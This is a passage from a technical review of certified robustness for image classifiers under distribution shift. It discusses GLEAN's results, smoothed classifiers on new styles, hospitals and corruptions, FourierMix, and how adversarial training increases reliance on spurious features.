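| Colored MNIST, GLEAN | 64.3 | 60.5 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 44.9 | 38.6 | 0.2466 |
| CelebA, Gaussian | 31 | 31 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 17 | 0.1218 |
| CelebA, MACER | 21 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0.0530 |
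| CelebA, SmoothAdv | 25 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0.0623 |
| CelebA, Consistency | 24 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.0989 |
| CelebA, GLEAN | 62 | 57 | 52 | 49 | 42 | 38 | 0.2326 |
| DomainNet, Gaussian | 33 | 32 | 28 | 24 | 22 | 19 | 0.1223 |
| DomainNet, MACER | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 27 | 0.1272 |
| DomainNet, SmoothAdv | 27 | 26 | 25 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 0.1097 |
| DomainNet, Consistency | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 0.1234 |
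| DomainNet, GLEAN | 63 | 55 | 48 | 41 | 30 | 23 | 0.2088 |

At σ = 0.25 it was:

| Dataset and method | r = 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, GLEAN | 66.1 | 63.1 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 31.0 | 16.8 | 0.4100 |
| CelebA, Gaussian | 32 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 0.1999 |
| CelebA, MACER | 23 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 0.1337 |
| CelebA, SmoothAdv | 29 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.1085 |
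| CelebA, Consistency | 24 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 0.1923 |
| CelebA, GLEAN | 56 | 54 | 49 | 38 | 31 | 21 | 0.3772 |
| DomainNet, Gaussian | 32 | 30 | 25 | 24 | 18 | 11 | 0.2108 |
| DomainNet, MACER | 27 | 27 | 27 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 0.2440 |
| DomainNet, SmoothAdv | 33 | 29 | 23 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 0.1816 |
| DomainNet, Consistency | 26 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 0.2413 |
| DomainNet, GLEAN | 53 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 18 | 13 | 0.2749 |

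GLEAN has the highest ACR in every comparison. At a radius of 0.10 and σ = 0.12, it leads the best of the other methods by 44 points on Colored MNIST, 26 on CelebA and 23 on DomainNet. Other methods overtake it only on DomainNet, starting at a radius of 0.45 at the lower noise level and 0.50 at the higher one.

GLEAN's 64.3% accuracy on Colored MNIST means that it correctly classifies at least 60% of the digits whose color points to the wrong label. For SmoothAdv, the minimum is 19%.

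If the labels had the original 25% noise, as the score on uncolored digits suggests, GLEAN's accuracy is about 11 points below that of a perfect shape rule. But Qiao and colleagues do not mention flipped labels in their description of the dataset, and without flipped labels the gap would be 36 points. GLEAN's accuracy is close to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues measured for IRM without a certificate.

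The four older methods are a weak comparison because none of them discourages reliance on color. A better comparison would be a network trained with the IRM penalty and noisy images, then smoothed in the ordinary way. It would show whether moving the noise to the encoding helps.

### GLEAN against a constant classifier

The constant classifier's ACR is 0.229 at σ = 0.12 and 0.476 at σ = 0.25 on all three datasets. The last column below gives the largest published radius at which GLEAN's certified accuracy is at least 50%.

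| Dataset | σ | GLEAN's ACR | Relative to the constant classifier | At least 50% up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.12 | 0.2466 | 8% higher | 0.30 |
| CelebA | 0.12 | 0.2326 | 2% higher | 0.25 |
| DomainNet | 0.12 | 0.2088 | 9% lower | 0.15 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.25 | 0.4100 | 14% lower | 0.30 |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 0.3772 | 21% lower | 0.20 |
| DomainNet | 0.25 | 0.2749 | 42% lower | 0 |

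GLEAN beats the constant classifier on two datasets at the lower noise level and on none at the higher, although its certified accuracy at the same radius is similar at both levels. On CelebA, its certified accuracy at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 is 57%, 52%, 49% and 42% with σ = 0.12, and 54%, 52%, 49% and 43% with σ = 0.25. On the other two datasets, the results for the two noise levels differ by at most seven points at these radii. This is expected if R_z is the distance to a flat boundary, because σ then affects only the training and the maximum radius. Doubling σ roughly doubles the maximum radius, and over the added range the constant classifier stays at 50% while GLEAN's certified accuracy continues to fall.

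GLEAN's accuracy on Colored MNIST is 64% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. On DomainNet at σ = 0.25, its accuracy is 53%, barely better than guessing.

### How many images, and how the settings were chosen

All 200 certified accuracies published for CelebA and DomainNet are whole percentages, although the tables have room for a decimal. Qiao and colleagues probably certified 100 images from each dataset, or rounded the scores. With 100 images, chance could move an accuracy of 62% by about ten points either way, and CelebA's ACR of 0.2326 by about 0.04. GLEAN's lead of 0.004 over the constant classifier on CelebA and its deficit of 0.020 on DomainNet at the same noise level could then be due to chance. The deficits of 0.10 and 0.20 at σ = 0.25 are too large for that, and so are GLEAN's leads of more than 20 points over the other methods at small radii.

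The Colored MNIST scores do use the decimal place, which is consistent with a sample of 1,000 images or the full 10,000. With 1,000 images, chance could move the ACR at σ = 0.12 by about 0.013, slightly less than GLEAN's lead of 0.018. None of these margins includes variation between training runs, which Qiao and colleagues did not report.

A larger concern is that the GLEAN paper describes no validation set and no rule for choosing λ, the length of training or when to raise λ from 1. The increase came after 20 of 50 passes on CelebA and after 30 of 200 on DomainNet. In tests with λ from 10 to 1,000,000, certified accuracy on Colored MNIST rose until λ reached 10,000 and then leveled off. On CelebA it leveled off at about 1,000.

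IRM's results depend heavily on these choices. GLEAN's 64% to 66% is in the range that IRM reached in DomainBed only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings on images from the test domain. GLEAN's accuracy stays level when λ is above 10,000, which suggests that λ needs no fine adjustment. But choosing λ by accuracy on the training domains would favor a value small enough for the network to use color, so someone without test data would need another reason to choose a large one.

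Qiao and colleagues also don't explain how they set up the other four methods. They remark that such methods usually turn their robustness terms up as far as possible, which lowers accuracy at small radii. If they ran the four methods that way, that choice partly explains the gap at small radii.

### Removing the penalty or the Lipschitz layers

Qiao and colleagues also trained GLEAN without the IRM penalty, without the Lipschitz layers and without either. Removing the penalty made the results worse on all three datasets. This supports the view that the penalty is what reduces reliance on the spurious feature, as one would expect from comparing IRM with ERM.

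The Lipschitz layers helped slightly on Colored MNIST and also helped on CelebA, but on DomainNet the network did better without them. Qiao and colleagues attribute the gain on Colored MNIST to certification with causal factors. However, a Lipschitz limit doesn't favor shape over color, and the simple color rule satisfies it. The limit more likely acts as ordinary regularization, which would help on a small problem and hurt on a harder one. Qiao and colleagues themselves suggest that on DomainNet the limit reduces what the network can learn.

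Another problem is that the comparison is fair only at r = 0. Without the Lipschitz layers, L is unknown, so R_z, a distance between encodings, can't be converted into a definite distance between pixels. If an encoder stretches distances tenfold, an R_z of 0.4 may guarantee a radius of only 0.04 for the image. A higher curve for the unrestricted network therefore doesn't show higher certified accuracy. The longer version of the paper acknowledges that the unrestricted network has no guarantee and that its advantage cannot be proved.

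Zeng and colleagues measured what orthogonal layers cost on CIFAR-10, without any shift. They replaced more and more of a standard network's 18 blocks with orthogonal ones and put the noise after the last of these. At σ = 0.25 they found:

| Orthogonal blocks | Accuracy | ACR | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 18 | 80.2% | 0.478 | 12.7 |
| 5 of 18 | 79.7% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
| 9 of 18 | 77.6% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
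| 13 of 18 | 71.3% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

Applying the limit to the first few blocks reduces performance almost not at all, but GLEAN needs it on every layer except the last. Zeng and colleagues suspect that deep orthogonal networks are harder to train and less expressive.

Newer designs may reduce this drawback. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters, using an optimizer that keeps the weights orthogonal. These networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. GLEAN's network for DomainNet had only four convolutional layers and was trained on 2,000 images, so its result there is weak evidence of what a large Lipschitz encoder could do.

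### Related and later defenses

Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction or direct extension of GLEAN. Several other certified defenses share some of its parts.

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* combined causal reasoning with smoothing before GLEAN did, but for text. Its method, CISS, smooths in a learned semantic space and estimates how the label would respond to an intervention on the input, rather than how the two are correlated in the data. The guarantee covers word-substitution attacks, but not a reversed correlation between a spurious feature and the label.

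*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies an encoder's features, so that one guarantee can serve several tasks. It bounds the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction) between the encoder's smoothed and original features. Such a bound would hold whether the features encode color or shape.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, 2026) also puts the noise inside the network and keeps the overall Lipschitz constant at 2 or below. Certified accuracy rose by up to about 7.3% over earlier defenses, with the largest gain on chest X-rays. Like LipNeXt, this design has no penalty against features that are stable only within the training data. Combining a large Lipschitz encoder with such a penalty, and choosing its settings without using the test domain, would test GLEAN's idea better than the three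 small networks that Qiao and colleagues trained.

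## Smoothed classifiers on new art styles, new hospitals and corrupted images

The GLEAN experiments all reverse a correlation on purpose, but data usually changes in other ways when a classifier is in use. A new hospital may stain its tissue slides differently, or fog may make every photograph paler. Two research groups certified smoothed classifiers under such changes. One reported that certified robustness carries over to new domains, and the other that certified classifiers are not ready for real-world use. The losses they measured are probably more similar than these conclusions suggest.

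### An unseen style and an unseen hospital

PACS contains about 10,000 pictures in seven classes and four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained smoothed classifiers on some of the styles and certified them on a style left out of training. They used a base network pretrained on ImageNet and ran CERTIFY with its usual settings. The ACR against pixel changes was only about 6% lower on the unseen style, averaged over the choices of that style.

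On CAMELYON17, the loss was four times as large. This dataset has microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether an image contains a tumor. The group trained on images from four hospitals and certified on images from the fifth.

They also certified robustness to geometric changes such as rotation. The method, DeformRS, smooths over random rotation angles instead of pixel noise, so its guarantee covers a range of angles. On CAMELYON17, the certified radii for rotation stayed almost constant for both the familiar hospitals and the new one. Tissue has no top or bottom, so a rotated image looks like any other image of tissue.

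Visual similarity did not predict the drop in ACR on PACS. Alhamoud and colleagues measured similarity with FID, which compares the statistics of two image collections in the feature space of a trained network. Photographs were the style furthest from the other three, yet the ACR was higher on unseen photographs than on the training styles, by 0.1 for translations. This may be because the base network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The comparison also uses different pictures for the training and unseen styles, so it mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of each style. With only four styles, it is weak evidence about similarity in general.

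### What the 6% leaves out

Alhamoud and colleagues describe their ACR as the average "of correctly classified samples", but also write that they follow Zhai and colleagues, who count wrong answers as zero. If the average covers only correct answers, a classifier could get half its answers wrong on the new style without lowering its ACR, as long as the radii for its correct answers stayed the same.

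Other results in the paper support this narrower reading. On images with Gaussian noise at a level of 0.25, base classifiers trained on noise were right 91.4% of the time for familiar styles and 75.1% for the unseen one, a relative fall of 18%. If the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell in the same proportion and wrong answers counted as zero, correct answers would need radii about 14% larger on the unseen style for the ACR to fall by only 6%. That is possible, because the hardest images would no longer be among the correct answers, but it seems unlikely.

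The results for networks without certificates support the same conclusion. Alhamoud and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images, then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classified correctly under attack. The last column below divides it by ordinary accuracy, which gives the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack. Each cell shows the familiar domains first and the unseen domain second.

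| Dataset | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wild animals) | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

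Robust accuracy, which counts wrong answers as failures, falls by about a quarter on both PACS and CAMELYON17. The share of correct answers that survive attack falls by 8% on PACS and 24% on CAMELYON17. So a large gap between the datasets, like the fourfold gap in the certified results, appears only when wrong answers are excluded. This evidence is indirect because the attacked networks were trained differently and faced a different kind of perturbation.

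If the 6% covers only correct answers, the usual ACR fell by roughly 23% on PACS, since 0.82 × 0.94 is 0.77. The new hospital would then have reduced the ACR about as much as the new art style did, assuming that the smoothed classifier's accuracy there held up as well as in the table. The 6% could also be an absolute fall of 0.06, since the paper gives absolute differences for individual styles.

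On PACS, most of the loss in robustness comes from wrong answers, as it did on reversed colors, while at the new hospital most answers are still right but easier to change. Someone using a smoothed classifier could notice a loss like the one at the hospital without any labels, because the radii would shrink. They could not detect the color rule's failure this way, because its radii don't shrink when the colors reverse.

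### Camera traps at a new location

TerraIncognita has the largest drop in the table. It contains about 25,000 photographs of wild animals, in ten classes, taken by automatic cameras at four locations. When Alhamoud and colleagues tested on a location left out of training, robust accuracy fell from 52.85% to 3.96%. TRADES, a training method that penalizes differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy, did little better, falling from 58.64% to 5.49%.

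Reliance on the background is a plausible cause. An automatic camera photographs the same scene repeatedly, so if a species turns up mostly at one location, the scene predicts the species. At a new location this cue is missing, so the network would make more mistakes. Its remaining correct answers would rest on less evidence, so a small perturbation could overturn them. The table shows both effects.

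A new location changes the lighting, viewing angle and distance to the animals as well as the background, and the experiment did not separate these causes. Training on attacked images cannot fully explain the drop, because an ordinary network's accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 44.1%. The attack-trained network kept 38% of its accuracy, compared with 51% for the ordinary network, which would fit the idea that such training increases reliance on backgrounds. Pasting animals from the new location onto scenes from the training locations would test the background's effect directly. If robust accuracy recovered, the background would be the main cause.

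These attacks are weak evidence of what a smoothed classifier could certify on TerraIncognita. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 three-color image by 2 brightness levels gives an ℓ2 norm of about 3, which is three times the largest radius CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy at small radii could therefore be well above 4%.

*OODRobustBench* (2024) later ran attacks at a much larger scale, across 23 shifts between datasets. Robustness generalized poorly, but networks that were more robust on familiar data also tended to be more robust under shift. The results of Alhamoud and colleagues agree on both points. On all five datasets, TRADES had higher robust accuracy than the simpler training in both familiar and unseen domains, even on TerraIncognita, where both methods failed.

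### Why fog hurts more than noise

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) reached the more pessimistic conclusion in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. (Sun, Mao and colleagues, who criticized ACR, are a different group.) They certified smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images altered by 15 common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They grouped the corruptions by the frequencies they change. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, where low frequencies are broad changes across the picture and high frequencies are fine grain. Fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast mainly change the low frequencies, blurs mainly change the middle ones, and noise, pixelation and JPEG compression mainly change the high ones.

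The following ACRs are for Gaussian training, with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. Wrong answers count as zero.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Middle-frequency corruptions | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 | 0.155 |
| Fog alone | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Contrast alone | 0.137 | 0.027 |

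Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the ACR falls by 21% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 drop is close to the 23% estimated above for PACS, although the two papers describe their results very differently. SmoothAdv and MACER start from higher ACRs than Gaussian training on CIFAR-10, but fog still lowers their ACRs by 57%, compared with 59% for Gaussian training.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues trace the pattern to the noise used in training. In natural photographs, low-frequency waves are much stronger than high-frequency ones, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The noise therefore hides the fine detail in a training image but hardly affects its broad areas of light and dark. A network trained on such images presumably learns to ignore the detail and rely on the broad areas, which fog changes. Color in Colored MNIST also remains detectable under noise because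 it is spread over all the digit's pixels.

A further experiment tested whether the result depended on the choice of corruptions by adding a single wave with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to each test image, at every frequency in turn. All three training methods had ACRs below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies and did well at high ones. The training noise has a larger norm than the wave, about 14 on a CIFAR-10 image, but it is spread over 3,072 pixel values, so it rarely moves the image by more than 0.75 (three standard deviations) along any one wave pattern. The added wave is therefore far larger than the training noise in that direction. It is also four times the largest possible certified radius at σ = 0.25, so the low ACRs do not contradict any certificate.

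Gaussian noise may not fully explain this weakness. The 2022 published version of *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, by Sun, Mehra and colleagues, reports the same weakness in networks certified by interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each layer can produce and does not depend on random noise.

They also argue that the corrupted images are not simply too difficult, because some uncertified networks stay accurate on them. But they picked those networks from the top performers on the same benchmark. Comparing against an ordinary network with the same architecture, trained without noise, would better show how much of the loss is due to certified training. They report ACR and not accuracy, so it is unclear whether the certified networks misclassify foggy images or classify them correctly with small radii.

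### FourierMix

FourierMix, the remedy that Sun, Mehra and colleagues propose, alters training images at all frequencies. It works as follows:

1. Split the image into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).
2. Multiply every amplitude by a random factor, between 0.8 and 1.2 at the mildest setting and between 0.4 and 1.6 at the strongest. Each wave thus changes in proportion to its own strength.
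3. Shift every phase by a small random amount. The limit is tight because the phases carry most of what makes an object recognizable.
4. Turn the waves back into an image and blend it with a geometrically altered copy of the original.
5. Repeat this three times, average the results with random weights and blend the average with the original.

Training then adds Gaussian noise as usual. An extra loss term, hierarchical consistency regularization (HCR), rewards agreement between noisy copies of the same version of an image, and also between the original and its altered versions. The first part of this term resembles the Consistency method of Jeong and Shin, which the table includes for comparison. The figures are ACRs, and "corrupted" is the average over the 15 corruptions.

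| Training | CIFAR-10, original | Corrupted | Fog | ImageNet, original | Corrupted | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.187 | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.013 |
| Consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.013 |
| FourierMix alone | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.220 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| FourierMix with HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.275 | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.039 |

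On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, FourierMix with HCR has an ACR 27% above that of Gaussian training, but only 5% above that of Consistency. On ImageNet, it barely beats Consistency. Most of the improvement therefore comes from rewarding agreement, which also raises the ACR on the original images. On CIFAR-10, FourierMix with HCR does reduce the share of the ACR lost to fog. The ACR on foggy images is 41% of the ACR on the originals with Gaussian training, 44% with Consistency and 51% with FourierMix and HCR. On ImageNet, fog still removes about 95% of the ACR.

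A training method that raises the ACR on one set of corruptions can lower it on another. AutoAugment, which alters training images with a learned mix of operations, raised the ACR from 0.363 to 0.372 on these 15 corruptions but lowered it from 0.314 to 0.304 on a second set of ten. FourierMix with HCR raised the ACR on the second set from 0.314 to 0.419.

Adapting the network to the corrupted images did not help either. The proof for randomized smoothing assumes a fixed base classifier, so the network cannot keep adapting during certification. Sun, Mehra and colleagues therefore adapted it once for each type of corruption, using 500 unlabeled images, and then certified it. The average ACR dropped slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 or 0.357 depending on the method. They suspect that 500 images were too few.

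### A shift created by the defense itself

Few certified results from 2025 and 2026 seem to cover natural shifts. A related shift can arise inside the smoothed classifier, even on familiar images. Many newer smoothed classifiers clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before passing it to an ordinary classifier, which then does not need training on noisy images. The proof still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

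The cleaned copies are not quite like the originals, however. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) derive the difference. If ε is the noise that was added, in units of σ, and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it, the cleaned image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate stays in the cleaned image, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and cleaned versions grew steadily with σ. The classifier therefore classifies images unlike those it was trained on, which lowers its certified accuracy.

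Hedayatnia and colleagues reduce the problem by changing the classifier's training. For each training image, they search for noise that makes the denoised copy as hard as possible to classify, then train the classifier on that copy. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On a new domain, the denoiser might also make larger errors, because it was trained on particular images too, and those errors would add to the shift from the new domain itself.

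### How well the two kinds of shift sort these cases

A new art style, hospital or camera location is a diversity shift by the definition of Ye and colleagues, because the test images have features that the training images lack. Fog is also a diversity shift if the training images contain no fog. Colored MNIST, by contrast, is a pure correlation shift.

A classifier that follows a reversed feature does worse than guessing, as the four methods tested on reversed colors did. There is no particular reason to expect an unfamiliar feature to point to the wrong label, so accuracy may drop toward guessing but should not normally fall far below it. Even on TerraIncognita, which has ten classes, the attack-trained network classified 27.5% of the unperturbed images correctly.

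The size of a shift is a much poorer guide. Ye and colleagues estimated it by training a network to tell training images from test images and comparing the distributions of its features in the two sets. The last column below gives the relative fall in robust accuracy in the attack results of Alhamoud and colleagues.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | Robust accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
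| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 35% |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 25% |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 93% |
| CAMELYON17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 27% |

OfficeHome has by far the smallest shift but a larger loss than PACS. PACS and TerraIncognita have similar shifts and very different losses. Ye and colleagues warn that the size of a shift does not measure how hard it is to generalize. Their estimates of shift size are also rough. The estimate for CAMELYON17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error of 0.80, and the estimate for Colored MNIST is 0.55, although the formula gives 0.75.

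Some datasets have unexpected shifts. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, much like the unseen styles of PACS, but its estimated diversity shift is only 0.06 and its estimated correlation shift is 0.21. ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected to match the original test set, has an estimated correlation shift of 0.49, close to that of Colored MNIST. The kind of shift also depends on how researchers divide a dataset. Ye and colleagues found mainly diversity shift in DomainNet, while the version used to test GLEAN has correlation shift.

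The distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift has a deeper limit, as TerraIncognita shows, because it describes the data and not the features a network uses. A network that recognizes a species by the scene around it has learned a spurious correlation from the training data. Moving the camera to an unfamiliar place counts as diversity shift, and swapping the scenes of two species would count as correlation shift, but the network would make errors in both cases because it relies on the background.

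## Whether training for robustness increases reliance on spurious features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that training a model to resist adversarial attacks can make it more dependent on spurious features. Greater dependence on backgrounds as a result of such training may explain why the network trained on attacked images kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the ordinary network did at a new camera location in TerraIncognita. An older view predicts the opposite. According to *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), Ilyas and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues argued that adversarial attacks exploit a model's dependence on spurious features. If so, defending against attacks should also reduce that dependence.

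The two sides may be talking about different features. A tiny perturbation can erase a faint pattern of pixels that predicts the label, but replacing a background takes a very large one. *Adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked copies of its training images, should make the network stop relying on the faint pattern, and it may then rely more on the background. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the features they studied may differ from those in the older argument.

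### Why an attack makes a spurious feature useful

Moayeri and colleagues begin with a linear model in which the label Y is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about Y once the core features are known. All features are jointly Gaussian. Without an attack, a predictor with weights θ has an expected squared error of σ_θ². An attacker can change the features by any δ of size at most ε.

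Size can mean three things here. The ℓ2 norm is the one used for certified radii so far, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. In each case, the attacker's best move raises the absolute error by exactly ε‖θ‖_q. For an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. For an ℓ1 attack it is the largest absolute weight, and for an ℓ∞ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights. Squaring the increased error and averaging over the data gives the adversarial loss:

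L(θ) = σ_θ² + 2c₁ε·σ_θ·‖θ‖_q + ε²·‖θ‖_q², with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80.

The constant c₁ appears because the mean absolute value of a Gaussian error is c₁ times its standard deviation. The best predictor gives the spurious features no weight when there is no attack, but under attack it also matters to keep the weights small, and using a spurious feature can help do that.

Take one core feature X₁ with variance 1, and let Y = X₁ + W, where the noise W has a standard deviation of 0.1. A spurious feature X₂ also has variance 1, and its correlation with X₁ is 0.8. Compare a predictor that uses only X₁, with weights (1, 0), to a mixed one with weights (0.8, 0.2). At ε = 0.5 the losses are:

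| Attack | ‖θ‖_q, core only | ‖θ‖_q, mixed | Loss, core only | Loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.340 | 0.302 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.340 | 0.289 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.405 |
| ℓ∞, X₂ three times as large | 1 | 0.87 | 0.340 | 0.325 |

The mixed predictor does better under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks but worse under the ℓ∞ attack. In the last row, X₂ has the same correlation but three times the scale, so a weight of 0.067 gives the same predictions as 0.2 did before. The mixed predictor again does better there.

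For two features, the formula also gives exact conditions for when the best predictor uses X₂. Any attack pushes the best weight on X₁ below 1, and some weight on X₂ can make up part of the shortfall. Under an ℓ2 attack, a small weight on X₂ barely increases how far the attack can move the prediction, because √(θ₁² + θ₂²) barely changes while θ₂ is small. Under an ℓ1 attack, weight on X₂ has no effect on this distance until θ₂ exceeds θ₁. Under both attacks, the best predictor therefore uses X₂ even for very small ε, and stops only when the attack is so strong that ignoring both features is best (above an ε of about 1.6 for ℓ2 and 2.2 for ℓ1 in this example). Under an ℓ∞ attack, a unit of weight on either feature increases the distance equally, so the best predictor uses X₂ only if its correlation with X₁ multiplied by its scale relative to X₁ exceeds 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the scale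 of X₂ would have to be more than 1.25 times that of X₁.

Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model used only core features, the attacker would use the whole budget on them, and the spurious features would become more useful because they were not attacked. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so this advantage disappears unless the spurious features are too large to cancel within that budget. In their example, with two core and three spurious features, the share of squared weight on the spurious features rose with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. For large ℓ1 budgets, this share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious.

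If the correlation between X₁ and X₂ reverses to −0.8, the mixed predictor's ordinary squared error rises from 0.026 to 0.154, while the core-only predictor's error stays at 0.010.

This model assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as a bird and its background do. But color and shape share pixels in Colored MNIST, and Moayeri and colleagues name color as a case their theory may not cover.

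### Twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 publicly available networks trained on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s, two standard image networks of different depth. For each architecture, five networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks with ε from 0.25 to 5, and five against ℓ∞ attacks of 0.5 to 8 brightness levels. The baselines were the same two architectures with ordinary training.

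Two of the tests swap backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background, taken from another image of either the same class or a random class. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy between these two cases. The equivalent on Waterbirds is the difference in accuracy between birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on the other kind. For this test, Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new last layer, which left the features learned in adversarial training unchanged.

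| Networks with a larger gap than the ordinary baseline | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Training for ℓ2 robustness clearly increased reliance on spurious features, and the accuracy gaps grew almost steadily with ε. The ResNet-50 trained at ε = 5 lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. With ℓ∞ training, five or six of the ten networks showed increased reliance, which is about what chance would produce.

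Another test adds noise to either the object or its surroundings and compares how much accuracy drops. ℓ2 training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the surroundings, both on a dataset with ten classes and on ImageNet with a thousand. ℓ∞ training did so only with ten classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest this is because, with a thousand classes, a small change can make one class's typical background look like another's, so the background counts as a small-scale feature.

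All of these networks also classify ordinary images less accurately. The ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 75.8% to 56.1% when it is trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Poor object recognition, whatever its cause, may make a network rely more on backgrounds, so the best control would be an ordinary network of equal accuracy. There is one close match in the collection. The ResNet-50 trained at ε = 1 scores 70.4% and the ordinary ResNet-18 scores 69.8%, although the two also differ in depth.

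Adversarially trained networks have lower ordinary accuracy, so Moayeri and colleagues compare networks by their accuracy on two other test sets as a fraction of their ordinary accuracy. ObjectNet shows household objects in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-C contains corrupted ImageNet images, whose backgrounds still match their labels. The fraction was roughly the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but it was lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts accuracy under a shift only if the shift breaks spurious correlations.

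The word "only" is too strong. The ImageNet-C tests used the noise, blur and digital corruptions but left out the weather ones, including fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain earlier results in which adversarial training made networks worse under fog and low contrast. In one of those results, accuracy under the strongest contrast corruption fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog doesn't reverse the link between a background and a label, though, and ObjectNet's rotations and viewpoints may also account for part of the accuracy loss on that dataset. The background swaps are better evidence because they change little besides the background.

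### A color cue that helps under attack

Moayeri and colleagues also added a color cue to CIFAR-10. They raised every value in the red channel by 0.25 in images from five classes, and every value in the green channel by the same amount in images from the other five. At the strongest setting, 95% of the images followed this rule and 5% had the colors swapped. They trained the networks in the ordinary way and tested them on images with the same correlation.

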